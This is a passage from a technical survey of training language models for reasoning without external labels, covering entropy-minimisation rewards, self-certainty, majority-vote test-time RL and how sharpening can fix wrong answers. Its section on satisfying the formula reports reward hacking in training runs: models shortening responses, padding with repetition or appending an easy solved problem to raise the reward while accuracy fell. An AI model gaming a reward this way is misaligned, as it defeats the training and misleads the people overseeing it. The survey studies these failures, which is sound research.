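| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues revised the second row to a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, prompting alone produced much of the gain. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored 35.3%, 46.8% and 51.4%. Training with EMPO did no better than this for the smallest model and about seven points better for the largest.

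### Three uses of token entropy

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used token probabilities in three ways. Two of them change the model's weights:

- EM-FT (fine-tuning) samples one rollout per prompt and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower the entropy at each position of that rollout.
- EM-RL (reinforcement learning) samples four rollouts per prompt and uses either their negative token entropy or their log-probability as the reward, summed over the rollout in both cases.

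EM-FT and the token-entropy version of EM-RL have the same stated goal but make different updates. The gradient of the expected total entropy has two parts:

∇E[Σₜ Hₜ] = E[Σₜ ∇Hₜ] + E[(Σₜ Hₜ) ∇log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of the rollout y. The first part makes the model more certain at each position of the rollouts it already produces. The second makes rollouts with low entropy more common. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that EM-FT follows only the first part and token-entropy EM-RL only the second. The log-probability version follows the full gradient, because there the other part averages to zero.

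Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and a second 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 coding prompts. One of their comparison methods, RLOO, is similar to GRPO and measures each rollout against the average of the others.

| | Mathematics, five benchmarks | Coding, two benchmarks | Relative compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.9% | 22.3% | – |
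| EM-FT | 40.2% | 22.8% | 1 |
| EM-RL, log-probability | 41.6% | 26.4% | 13 |
| EM-RL, token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% | 13 |
| Agreement between rollouts | 40.7% | not applicable | 13 |
| GRPO with gold labels | 42.1% | 25.4% | 13 |
| RLOO with gold labels | 43.9% | 27.5% | 13 |

Fine-tuning achieved most of the gain in mathematics with a thirteenth of the compute, but gained almost nothing in coding. The reward versions performed nearly as well as training with checked answers in both. The researchers stopped all the reinforcement learning runs early based on a validation set, so the figures don't cover longer training.

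EM-INF, the remaining method, does not change the model's weights. At each position, the model produces a raw score for every token, and these scores determine the probabilities. EM-INF adjusts the scores directly, taking 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower the entropy of the probabilities and stopping if the entropy reaches a floor set between 0.1 and 0.5. It then samples the next token as usual. The most likely token always remains the most likely, so the method would have no effect if the model always chose that token instead of sampling.

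Lowering the sampling temperature also concentrates probability, but it preserves the order of all the tokens, whereas EM-INF can reorder those below the most likely one. Each EM-INF step changes a token's score in proportion to p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy. This change is negative when p is below e^−H, but the factor p makes it tiny for very rare tokens, so a moderately unlikely token can fall below a very unlikely one.

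EM-INF's most striking result was on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, where it raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6% to 10.7% on complete problems, above GPT-4o at 9.2%. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain is around four problems. On the subproblems, the model gained only 1.7 points and stayed well below GPT-4o. In mathematics, EM-INF raised three smaller models' average scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points, but simply lowering the temperature adaptively at each token did better for two of them. EM-INF needs only one rollout and took about a third as long as self-consistency. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) continues this work on reducing uncertainty while a model answers, without training it.

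### RENT and the tokens that matter

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used negative token entropy, averaged over the rollout, as the reward in GRPO. They called the method RENT (reinforcement learning via entropy minimisation) and tested it on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500, from 42.3% to 51.8% on AMC and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024.

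As in TTRL, the models trained on the test questions, except on GSM8K, which has its own training set. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B improved from 38.1% to 49.2%, while the other five models, which started between 74% and 96%, gained at most 1.1 points. The evidence for improvement on new problems therefore comes largely from one model.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT averaged 57.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for a majority-vote reward and 55.5% for self-certainty. Its lead over majority vote comes from AIME, where it scored about ten points higher, a difference of three questions. The two methods were level on the other four benchmarks.

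Prabhudesai and colleagues also examined which part of a rollout carries the useful signal by correlating confidence with accuracy for different selections of tokens. These included the first part of the response, the last part, random tokens, tokens after an equals sign, and the tokens of the final answer. The correlation was highest for the last few tokens of the response and low for both the opening part and the final answer alone.

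This last finding makes sense because, by the time a trace reaches "so the answer is", the preceding lines have usually determined the answer, whether they are right or wrong. In the first of the two cases calculated above, the model is certain of the answer token in every rollout, including those that end in 10 or 8. Its uncertainty occurs earlier, where the methods diverge.

### INTUITOR

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the gold-label reward in GRPO with self-certainty and changed nothing else. Their method, INTUITOR, samples seven rollouts for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and makes about one pass through the set. They tested the method on mathematics, on writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and on predicting a given program's output (CRUXEval-O).

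| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on MATH | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| INTUITOR | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Gold labels | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |

In mathematics, training with self-certainty as the reward worked slightly less well than training with the majority vote, which did as well as training with gold labels. In coding, which the training did not cover, self-certainty was clearly better than both. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole trace and not just its result, and they observed that models trained with INTUITOR began to reason in words before writing code. Some of the difference comes from simpler failures, as in one of their examples, where the model trained with gold labels returned the answer template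 with its placeholder unfilled. With larger models, the advantage on LiveCodeBench disappeared. INTUITOR scored 19.0% and gold labels 20.0% at 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% and 29.6% at 14 billion.

INTUITOR also worked on some models outside the Qwen family. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 43.6% to 47.6% in mathematics, compared with 49.4% with gold labels. OLMo-2 rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% with gold labels. Without instruction tuning, the Llama model's accuracy started near zero and stayed there.

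The method is sensitive to its settings. When the researchers moved from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one without changing the settings, training failed immediately. Before training, the larger model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and the reward strengthened this tendency. Using a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem fixed this.

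### One prompt and ten steps

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Like EM-FT, their method directly minimised the average token entropy of the model's own responses, and they ran it for ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500, and its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and coding rose from 29.2% to 51.1%.

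| Average over six benchmarks | Before | One prompt | Many prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% | 47.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (already trained with gold labels) | 49.3% | 44.5% | 48.2% |

Training on a single problem about wind can hardly teach a model to solve competition mathematics, so it must have brought out an ability the model already had. Gao and colleagues agree and describe the method as reshaping the model's output probabilities rather than as learning. The gains depend on the model and its previous training. They are very large for one base model, but absent or negative for models that have already had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

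Two features of the experiment make the main figure look better than a user could expect. First, Gao and colleagues used gold labels to choose the prompt. They measured how often the model solved each candidate problem and picked one where success varied most. If the model succeeds in a share c of its attempts, the variance is c(1 − c), which is greatest at one half. The rule therefore favours problems like A, with a variance of 0.25, over problems like B, with 0.21. Second, changing only the random seed changed average scores by up to a factor of two. The researchers repeated each experiment with at least 16 seeds, training 13,440 models in all, but the table gives peak scores. For these, they chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 because scores varied more at that temperature, which allowed higher peaks, although higher temperatures gave better averages.

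Entropy kept falling after the tenth step, but accuracy in mathematics began to decline, so entropy alone does not show when to stop.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later version of the work, addresses the concern that the models had already seen the test problems. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with such problems removed, and still report substantial gains after about ten training steps on one prompt.

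### When confidence goes with correctness

All these methods depend on traces with lower uncertainty being more likely to reach a correct result. Agarwal and colleagues say that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. Gao and colleagues assume that correct answers generally have lower entropy than incorrect ones.

GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so rewards used with it need the assumption to hold within each problem. On problem A, the model has to be more confident in the rollouts that end in 12 than in the others. It isn't enough for the model to be more confident on easy problems, which it gets right, than on hard ones, which it gets wrong.

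Much of the published support doesn't test whether a model's more confident rollouts on a given problem are more often correct. Prabhudesai and colleagues show that accuracy and confidence rise together during training, but the training is designed to raise confidence, so the curves show only that accuracy also improved. Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses on MATH-500 had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, most clearly after training with INTUITOR. That comparison pools all the problems, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, since they would be hard to explain if confident rollouts were no more often correct than other rollouts on the same problem.

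The assumption sometimes fails. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with entropy minimisation, its score on MATH-500 rose from 40.6% to between 41.0% and 42.2%, while training with gold labels raised it to 52.0%. All three entropy-based versions lowered the model's score on Minerva's mathematics problems by more than three points. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on predicting whether a person would agree with a new statement, given other statements about that person's values. It got 65.9% right before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after it. The researchers suggest that the model's confidence on this task reflects generalisations from its pretraining data, which are a poor guide to one individual.

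*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) examines when changes in entropy during reasoning track correctness. Part of the difficulty is that a reasoning step can carry information about the answer the model will give, but this is also information about the correct answer only on some problems. As a trace on problem B proceeds towards 10, each step makes the model's eventual answer easier to predict, and entropy falls just as it does on the way to 12.

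### Satisfying the formula without reasoning better

A model can also raise its reward in ways unrelated to whether its answer is right. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. When the reward is whole-sequence probability or summed log-probability, the easiest way to increase it is to write shorter responses.

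Averaging entropy over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding a response with predictable text. Suppose a 100-token response has ten uncertain positions of 1 bit each and almost no entropy elsewhere, so its average entropy is 0.1 bits per token. Adding 100 tokens of repetition, which the model can predict almost perfectly, lowers the average to about 0.05 bits without changing the reasoning.

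He et al. compared five rewards on the same task to see whether such shortcuts appear in practice. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, tuned the settings separately for each reward, and tracked entropy, response length, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks.

| Reward | What happened in training |
| --- | --- |
| Whole-sequence probability | Responses became very short |
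| Token-level entropy, averaged | Entropy fell through repetition |
| Log-probability, averaged | Entropy fell through repetition |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |

In theory, all five rewards sharpen the model's distribution, but they differ in the shortcuts a model can use to increase them. He et al. suggest that self-certainty declines slowly because comparison with a uniform distribution pushes the model less aggressively than maximising probability directly. The majority vote ignores token probabilities, so shortening or padding a response can increase the reward only if it changes the answer.

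Zhao and colleagues found the same shortcuts with other models. Under an entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already prone to repetition, ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. The stronger Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak as with self-certainty, then declined steadily as its responses grew longer. When the reward was summed log-probability, responses rapidly became shorter and accuracy fell. Normalising for length would probably mitigate this, according to He and colleagues, but when Zhao and colleagues tried average log-probability on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses became too long and training became unstable.

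Training on self-certainty can also fail. Zhao and colleagues ran a version in which a fixed copy of the untrained model scored the rollouts. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its response. The fixed scorer gave this easy text high self-certainty scores, so the reward rose while response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the current model did the scoring, as in normal INTUITOR training. Using self-certainty directly as a loss, in the manner of EM-FT, improved results at first but also ended in collapse. They attribute the GRPO version's greater stability to using self-certainty only to rank rollouts against each other.

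## What repeated self-reinforcement does to a single problem

A majority-vote reward offers fewer shortcuts than a confidence reward, but over many updates it still shifts probability on each problem to the leading answer, until the model gives hardly any other. This is an extreme form of sharpening, which means moving probability towards outputs the model already favours.

### The effect of one update

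He and colleagues derive this effect from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. The new policy π should earn a high reward without moving far from the current policy π₀:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for rollout y, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over rollouts from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises change from π₀.

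To solve this, let π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is greatest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Under a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for rollouts that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every majority rollout by e^(1/β), leaves the others as they are, and divides everything by Z. If p is the probability of the majority answer, then

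new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Equivalently, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). The table sets e^(1/β) = 2 and applies the formula three times to the toy problems, assuming enough votes are sampled that the most likely answer wins each time.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer, both problems | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
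| Correct answer, problem B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Entropy of the answers, both problems | 1.49 bits | 1.24 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.61 bits |
| pass@8, problem B | 94% | 83% | 64% | 42% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 89% on problem A because the majority answer is correct. It falls from 30% to 7% on problem B, so finding the correct answer there takes many more samples.

The update changes nothing else. On problem B, 12 starts out 1.5 times as likely as 8 and remains so while both decline. The traces that reach the majority answer also keep their relative probabilities, so a trace that reaches it by faulty reasoning becomes more likely by the same factor as a sound one.

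### Repeating the update

The gains compound because each round measures change from the policy the previous round produced. If every round measured it from the untrained model instead, the majority answer's probability in this example would rise to 0.67 and stay there. Anchoring to the untrained model only helps if β is large. At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, and the majority answer's probability still rises from 0.5 to 0.99995 with a fixed anchor.

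He and colleagues prove that, with a moving anchor, p tends to 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same throughout and every step raises its probability. The policy then converges to the original policy restricted to rollouts that end in the first majority answer. According to the theorem, the remaining error 1 − p shrinks geometrically, by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step.

That rate applies only if each round reaches the optimum π*. In practice, a training step covers only a fraction of the distance to π*, written η in the appendix. With e^(1/β) = 2 and η = 1, the error eventually halves with each step. With η = 0.1, it eventually shrinks by only 5% per step, so halving it takes about 14 steps. Assuming only that every step raises p is not enough, because p could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at, say, 0.7. The proof therefore assumes that η stays above a fixed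 positive minimum.

Even with full updates, the error only gradually comes to shrink at this rate. In the table it falls from 0.50 to 0.33, 0.20 and then 0.11, so the ratios between successive errors are 0.67, 0.60 and 0.56. The appendix gives the limiting rate as a bound on every step, but all three ratios exceed it. The conclusion still holds, because the ratio falls as p rises and so is never higher than at the first step.

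To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose at each of the first ten steps. The shares started between 7% and 15% and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. On one problem, the share of rollouts giving other answers fell from 8.9% at step 20 to 0.2% at step 50, an average drop of about 12% per step. However, chance affects the majority far less with 1,024 rollouts than in ordinary runs, which use between 8 and 64.

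He et al. also sketch a similar argument for rewards based on a rollout's probability. The more likely of two rollouts gets a higher reward, so each update increases the ratio of their probabilities. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because it rewards distance from a uniform distribution.

### Sharpening towards the likeliest response

An earlier account of sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), deals with whole responses rather than answers. The researchers, who are not the group that fine-tuned PaLM on its majority answers, ask how a model can improve without feedback, given that processing its own outputs cannot create information it lacks. They suggest that the model has knowledge it cannot easily express. It can quickly compute the probability of any given response, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst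 case, so no known method does it quickly for every input. Training the model to produce such responses directly saves it from searching for them each time, but teaches it no new facts.

The reward in this theory is the log-probability of a response under the untrained model, and it stays fixed during training. Putting r(y) = log π₀(y) into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

As β approaches zero, the log-probability reward moves all the probability to the single most likely trace, whereas a majority-vote reward favours the answer with the highest total probability across its traces. The two rewards can therefore favour different answers. Suppose the 0.5 for answer 12 on problem A comes from 50 traces with probability 0.01 each, the 0.3 for answer 10 from three traces with 0.1 each, and the 0.2 for answer 8 from 20 traces with 0.01 each. A majority-vote reward shifts probability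 towards 12. With β = 1, the log-probability reward squares the probability of each trace, and after rescaling, the wrong answer 10 has 81%.

Huang and colleagues tested whether more probable responses are better, using six tasks and seven models. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often worked better than taking the most probable token at every step. For one small model on MATH, correct responses were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones, although this comparison pools easy and hard problems. Their guarantee for the fine-tuning version of this method also requires that the model, before fine-tuning, gives the best responses enough probability for sampling to find them.

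### When sharpening helps

In both theories, the untrained model determines the outcome of training. Under a majority-vote reward, a correct answer that is not the model's most probable answer loses probability in every round, however small the gap. If the correct answer starts at 0.41 and a wrong one at 0.40, the correct answer's probability tends to 1, but if the figures are swapped, it tends to 0. On a single problem, then, the method helps only if the model's initial most probable answer is correct. He et al. express this as a condition that confidence must match correctness.

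If each problem in a dataset evolved separately, single-sample accuracy would end up at the share of problems on which the correct answer was the most common one at the start. This share is the original model's majority-vote accuracy with very many samples. Because all samples for a problem would agree, pass@k would fall to the same value. For a model like the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, with 43% by majority vote and 85% on pass@256, single-sample accuracy and pass@256 would both end near 43%.

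Models trained with TTRL have done better than their initial majority vote, so this account is incomplete. Training on one problem also changes the answers to others. Wilson and colleagues find that wrong votes do little harm to an update when errors on different problems are unrelated.

### Why more votes do not correct a wrong majority

Taking more votes corrects labels that are wrong by chance, but not labels that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, a distinction Wang and colleagues make.

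Their bound for m votes between two possible answers, e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²), follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Under that inequality, the average of m independent yes-or-no outcomes falls t or more below its expected value with probability at most e^(−2mt²). If ρ, the probability of a correct rollout, is above one half, the vote goes wrong only when the observed share of correct rollouts is at least ρ − ½ below ρ, so t is ρ − ½. If ρ is below one half, the same bound limits the probability that the vote is right.

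The exact probabilities for ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4 mirror each other.

| Votes | Label correct if ρ = 0.6 | Label correct if ρ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |
| 257 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The bound is much looser than these figures, allowing a 27% chance of missing the likelier answer at 65 votes when the true chance is about 5%. It still correctly shows that more votes make a miss less likely. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes therefore make it rarer for the correct answer to be chosen as the label and reinforced.

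If ρ is 0.6 on 70% of the problems in a dataset and 0.4 on the rest, 46% of the labels are wrong with one vote, 41% with nine and 32% with 65. More votes bring the error rate closer to 30%, the share of problems whose most likely answer is wrong, but never below it. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can lead with less than half the votes, but the limit is the same.

In an experiment on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem, using more rollouts made label accuracy vary less and training steadier. Wang and colleagues' method also targets chance errors, because it is generally impossible to tell from a model's outputs alone that its most probable answer is wrong.

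### When the lead can change

The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is doubtful when two answers start close together. Even on problem B, eight votes return the most likely answer, 10, only about 68% of the time, so some early updates reinforce a different answer.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) worked out how such races end. They trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, without a KL penalty. The models answered without a reasoning trace, so the policy for each question was just ten probabilities. A question counted as decided once one option's probability reached 95%.

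In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own adjustable score. The runner-up then wins with approximately the probability that a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds

log(p₁/p₂) / (σ√η)

where p₁ and p₂ are the initial probabilities of the two leading answers, η is now the size of a training step, and σ measures the noise that the votes add over the whole race. With a tie at the start, the runner-up wins half the time. If the expression equals 1 it wins 16% of the time, and if it equals 2 about 2%. Smaller steps favour the initial leader, because the noise has more time to average out.

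In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the score of a trailing answer also shifts the scores of the two leaders, often by different amounts. The runner-up can therefore overtake a narrow leader even without noise. Before training, Hwang and colleagues ran a simulation that included this effect. It predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes themselves.

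The winning answer usually takes the lead early. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the runs, but in 90% of the runs the leading answer stopped changing long before a typical run was decided. In the experiments that continued after the decision, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

Chance can therefore decide the outcome when the leading answers are close, sometimes in favour of the correct one. For the smallest Qwen model, the second-place answer was correct and the leading one wrong on 113 of the 500 questions. But when one answer is well ahead, the results agree with the theorem. These results are for single-letter answers, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for long reasoning.

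### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. tested sharpening more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens rather than a majority vote, so the experiment tests the wider claim about intrinsic rewards, not the theorem itself.

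They tracked the answer the model gave when it took the likeliest token at every step. On 22 of the 25 problems, this answer was still right or still wrong at the end, and the model had become more confident in it. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. That is a 12% rate of change, but with so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

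The three exceptions fit the theory better than they first appear to. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct from early on, even though the model's token-by-token answer was wrong, and training moved the model towards the highest-reward rollouts. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. The outcome depended on which rollouts the reward favoured, which a single answer from the untrained model does not reliably indicate.

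### Wrong majorities on hard problems

Sharpening helps only when the majority answer is correct. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. To keep popular wrong answers from reinforcing themselves, they check rollouts with a code interpreter and give those that pass more weight in the vote.

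Their results for ordinary TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show the effect of difficulty.

| MATH-500 level | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (hardest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
| After TTRL | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

Similar starting scores led to very different results, as in Zuo and colleagues' separate runs on each level, but here the gap between the easiest and hardest levels is wider, at 48 points. This is probably because a wrong answer led the vote more often on hard problems, while on easy problems the correct answer led even when few rollouts reached it, since the others were unfinished or spread across different wrong answers.

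In the most extreme case, almost every majority answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where only 0.8% of its samples were correct at the start, or about eight out of 960. The accuracy of the labels stayed close to zero throughout training. The average share of rollouts that gave the most common answer still rose to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero. All four methods they compared, including their own, collapsed on this model and benchmark.

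The model had almost no accuracy to lose, so the drop means little, but the run is evidence that agreement can become nearly complete when hardly any labels are right. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered the same model's score from 39.5% to 10.9%. Training used 1,351 questions, so effects between problems may have contributed to this drop. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1% to 17.4% on AIME 2025 with TTRL, so a low starting score does not rule out a gain.

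The scores in this comparison also suggest that models had come to give the same answer every time to many questions. If a model does this on all 30 questions, its accuracy must be a multiple of 1/30. Eight of the ten TTRL runs, which covered five models and two years of AIME, finished without collapsing. Five of those eight final scores are multiples of 1/30 to the nearest tenth of a percent (3.3%, 3.3%, 13.3%, 16.7% and 20.0%), while none of the ten starting scores is. With 32 samples per question, a score would match by chance only about once in 32 runs.

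### The correct-answer extinction window

Even when training fails to improve a model on a problem, the correct answer may win some of the early votes. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL runs with three models on four mathematics benchmarks, again without a KL penalty. They selected the problems that a model had never solved or had got worse at by the end, and measured how often the correct answer won the vote. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, this rate fell from about 58% to almost zero by the last third of training. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win the vote, the correct-answer extinction window. It covered about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME.

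Part of this fall comes from the selection, since problems chosen because they ended with the wrong answer will have few correct votes near the end. The starting figure is more informative. If the correct answer won most of the early votes, the lead must have changed on many of these problems, because a stable majority would have kept the correct answer. Close races like those Hwang and colleagues analysed could explain this, as could updates from other problems.

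To detect the window without gold labels, Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It typically peaks early and then drops as the votes settle, before accuracy visibly declines. On MATH-500 with the Llama model, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had dropped. But the flip rate also drops when the votes settle on correct answers, so a drop can indicate that the window is closing without showing whether the majority answers are correct.

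Lin and colleagues also count how many problems got better or worse. In the Llama run, 60.2% of the MATH-500 problems deteriorated and only 0.2% went from unsolved to solved. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 15.8% and 0.6%. The Llama count is hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The category definitions and reported average losses would allow a final accuracy of at most about 45%. Averages may well hide damage to individual problems, but this count does not reliably measure how much.

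Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to training:

- It reduces the reward for problems whose majority answer has changed often in the last five steps.
- While a problem's flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It skips most updates on problems where the lead changed often earlier and one answer now dominates.

In the example with eight rollouts, the small reward would go to the correct answer 12, which has three votes on problem B, and also to the wrong answer 10 on problem A. This slows sharpening on both problems, which gives a correct minority more time but also delays a correct majority.

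| Average over four benchmarks | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

Most of TTRL-Guard's gain over TTRL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from AIME 2025, where it scored 24.1% compared with 15.6% for TTRL, a difference of two or three questions. On the other three benchmarks, it gained between 1.0 and 1.9 points. Whether it improves on TTRL with Llama depends on which TTRL result is used as the baseline. TTRL-Guard reached 57.3% on MATH-500, compared with 52.1% for TTRL in the same experiments, but Wang and colleagues report 57.4% for ordinary TTRL with this model and Liao and colleagues report 61.6%.

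According to Lin and colleagues, the method works best when a model starts with 30% to 70% accuracy, and its settings may need tuning for each dataset. A model that starts near zero, like the smallest one on AIME 2025, produces too few correct answers for the method to preserve.

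## Why wrong labels can still improve a model

A majority vote only returns the answer a model already favours. If training on a problem affected only that problem, it would make the favoured answer more frequent and could correct a wrong one only where the vote was close. Yet when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on MATH-500, its majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. A correct answer must have replaced a wrong one as the majority answer on at least 94 of the 500 problems, so training on some problems seems to correct the model's answers to others.

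### Training on wrong answers and testing on other problems

He et al. tested this transfer in two experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one, they chose six MATH-500 problems on which the rollout with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained the model on each problem separately for 100 passes. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens, not a majority vote. They then tested the model on two other problems that it had answered wrongly before training, and it answered both correctly.

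The two test problems are the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the researchers trained on them directly, because their highest-reward rollouts were usually correct. They were therefore not a random choice, and any training that made the model generally more confident might have corrected them. The experiment shows that sharpening on one problem carries over to others, but it doesn't show how often this helps.

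The other experiment did use majority votes. He and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each problem in a set of about 17,000 and picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. During training they took a fresh vote over eight rollouts for each problem. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 votes were correct. After 100 steps none were, and the rollouts were converging on the wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

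He and colleagues attribute this to localised overfitting, meaning that with so few problems the model memorises individual answers and its general behaviour hardly changes. That could explain why the wrong labels did little harm elsewhere, but not why accuracy there went up.

Some of the gain may come from behaviour that is rewarded even when the label is wrong, such as finishing a solution and putting the answer in the right place. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) started with a set of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that earlier researchers had used as labels. They removed the 16.4% that were actually correct and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its single answers became more accurate than before training, but no more accurate than those of a model rewarded only for putting an answer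 in a box. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct labels, and its pass@k for k above 1 fell below the untrained model's by up to 6.1 points.

A model trained only on wrong labels therefore seems to learn to present an answer and commit to it, which may also explain the gains in the 32-problem experiment. In ordinary majority-vote training, however, some labels are right, and the outcome depends on whether the wrong labels undo the effect of the right ones.

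### Adding up the errors in a batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that they mostly don't, because each training step combines many problems into one change to parameters that all problems share. The gradient gᵢ for problem i is the direction in which its rewards push those parameters. For a batch of B problems, the update is

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B, with gᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∇log π(yᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the advantage of rollout j on problem i and π(yᵢⱼ) is the probability of that rollout. If the majority answer to a problem is correct, gold labels would give the same gradient. The majority-vote update G_mv and the gold update G_gold therefore differ only through the problems with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues write

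G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

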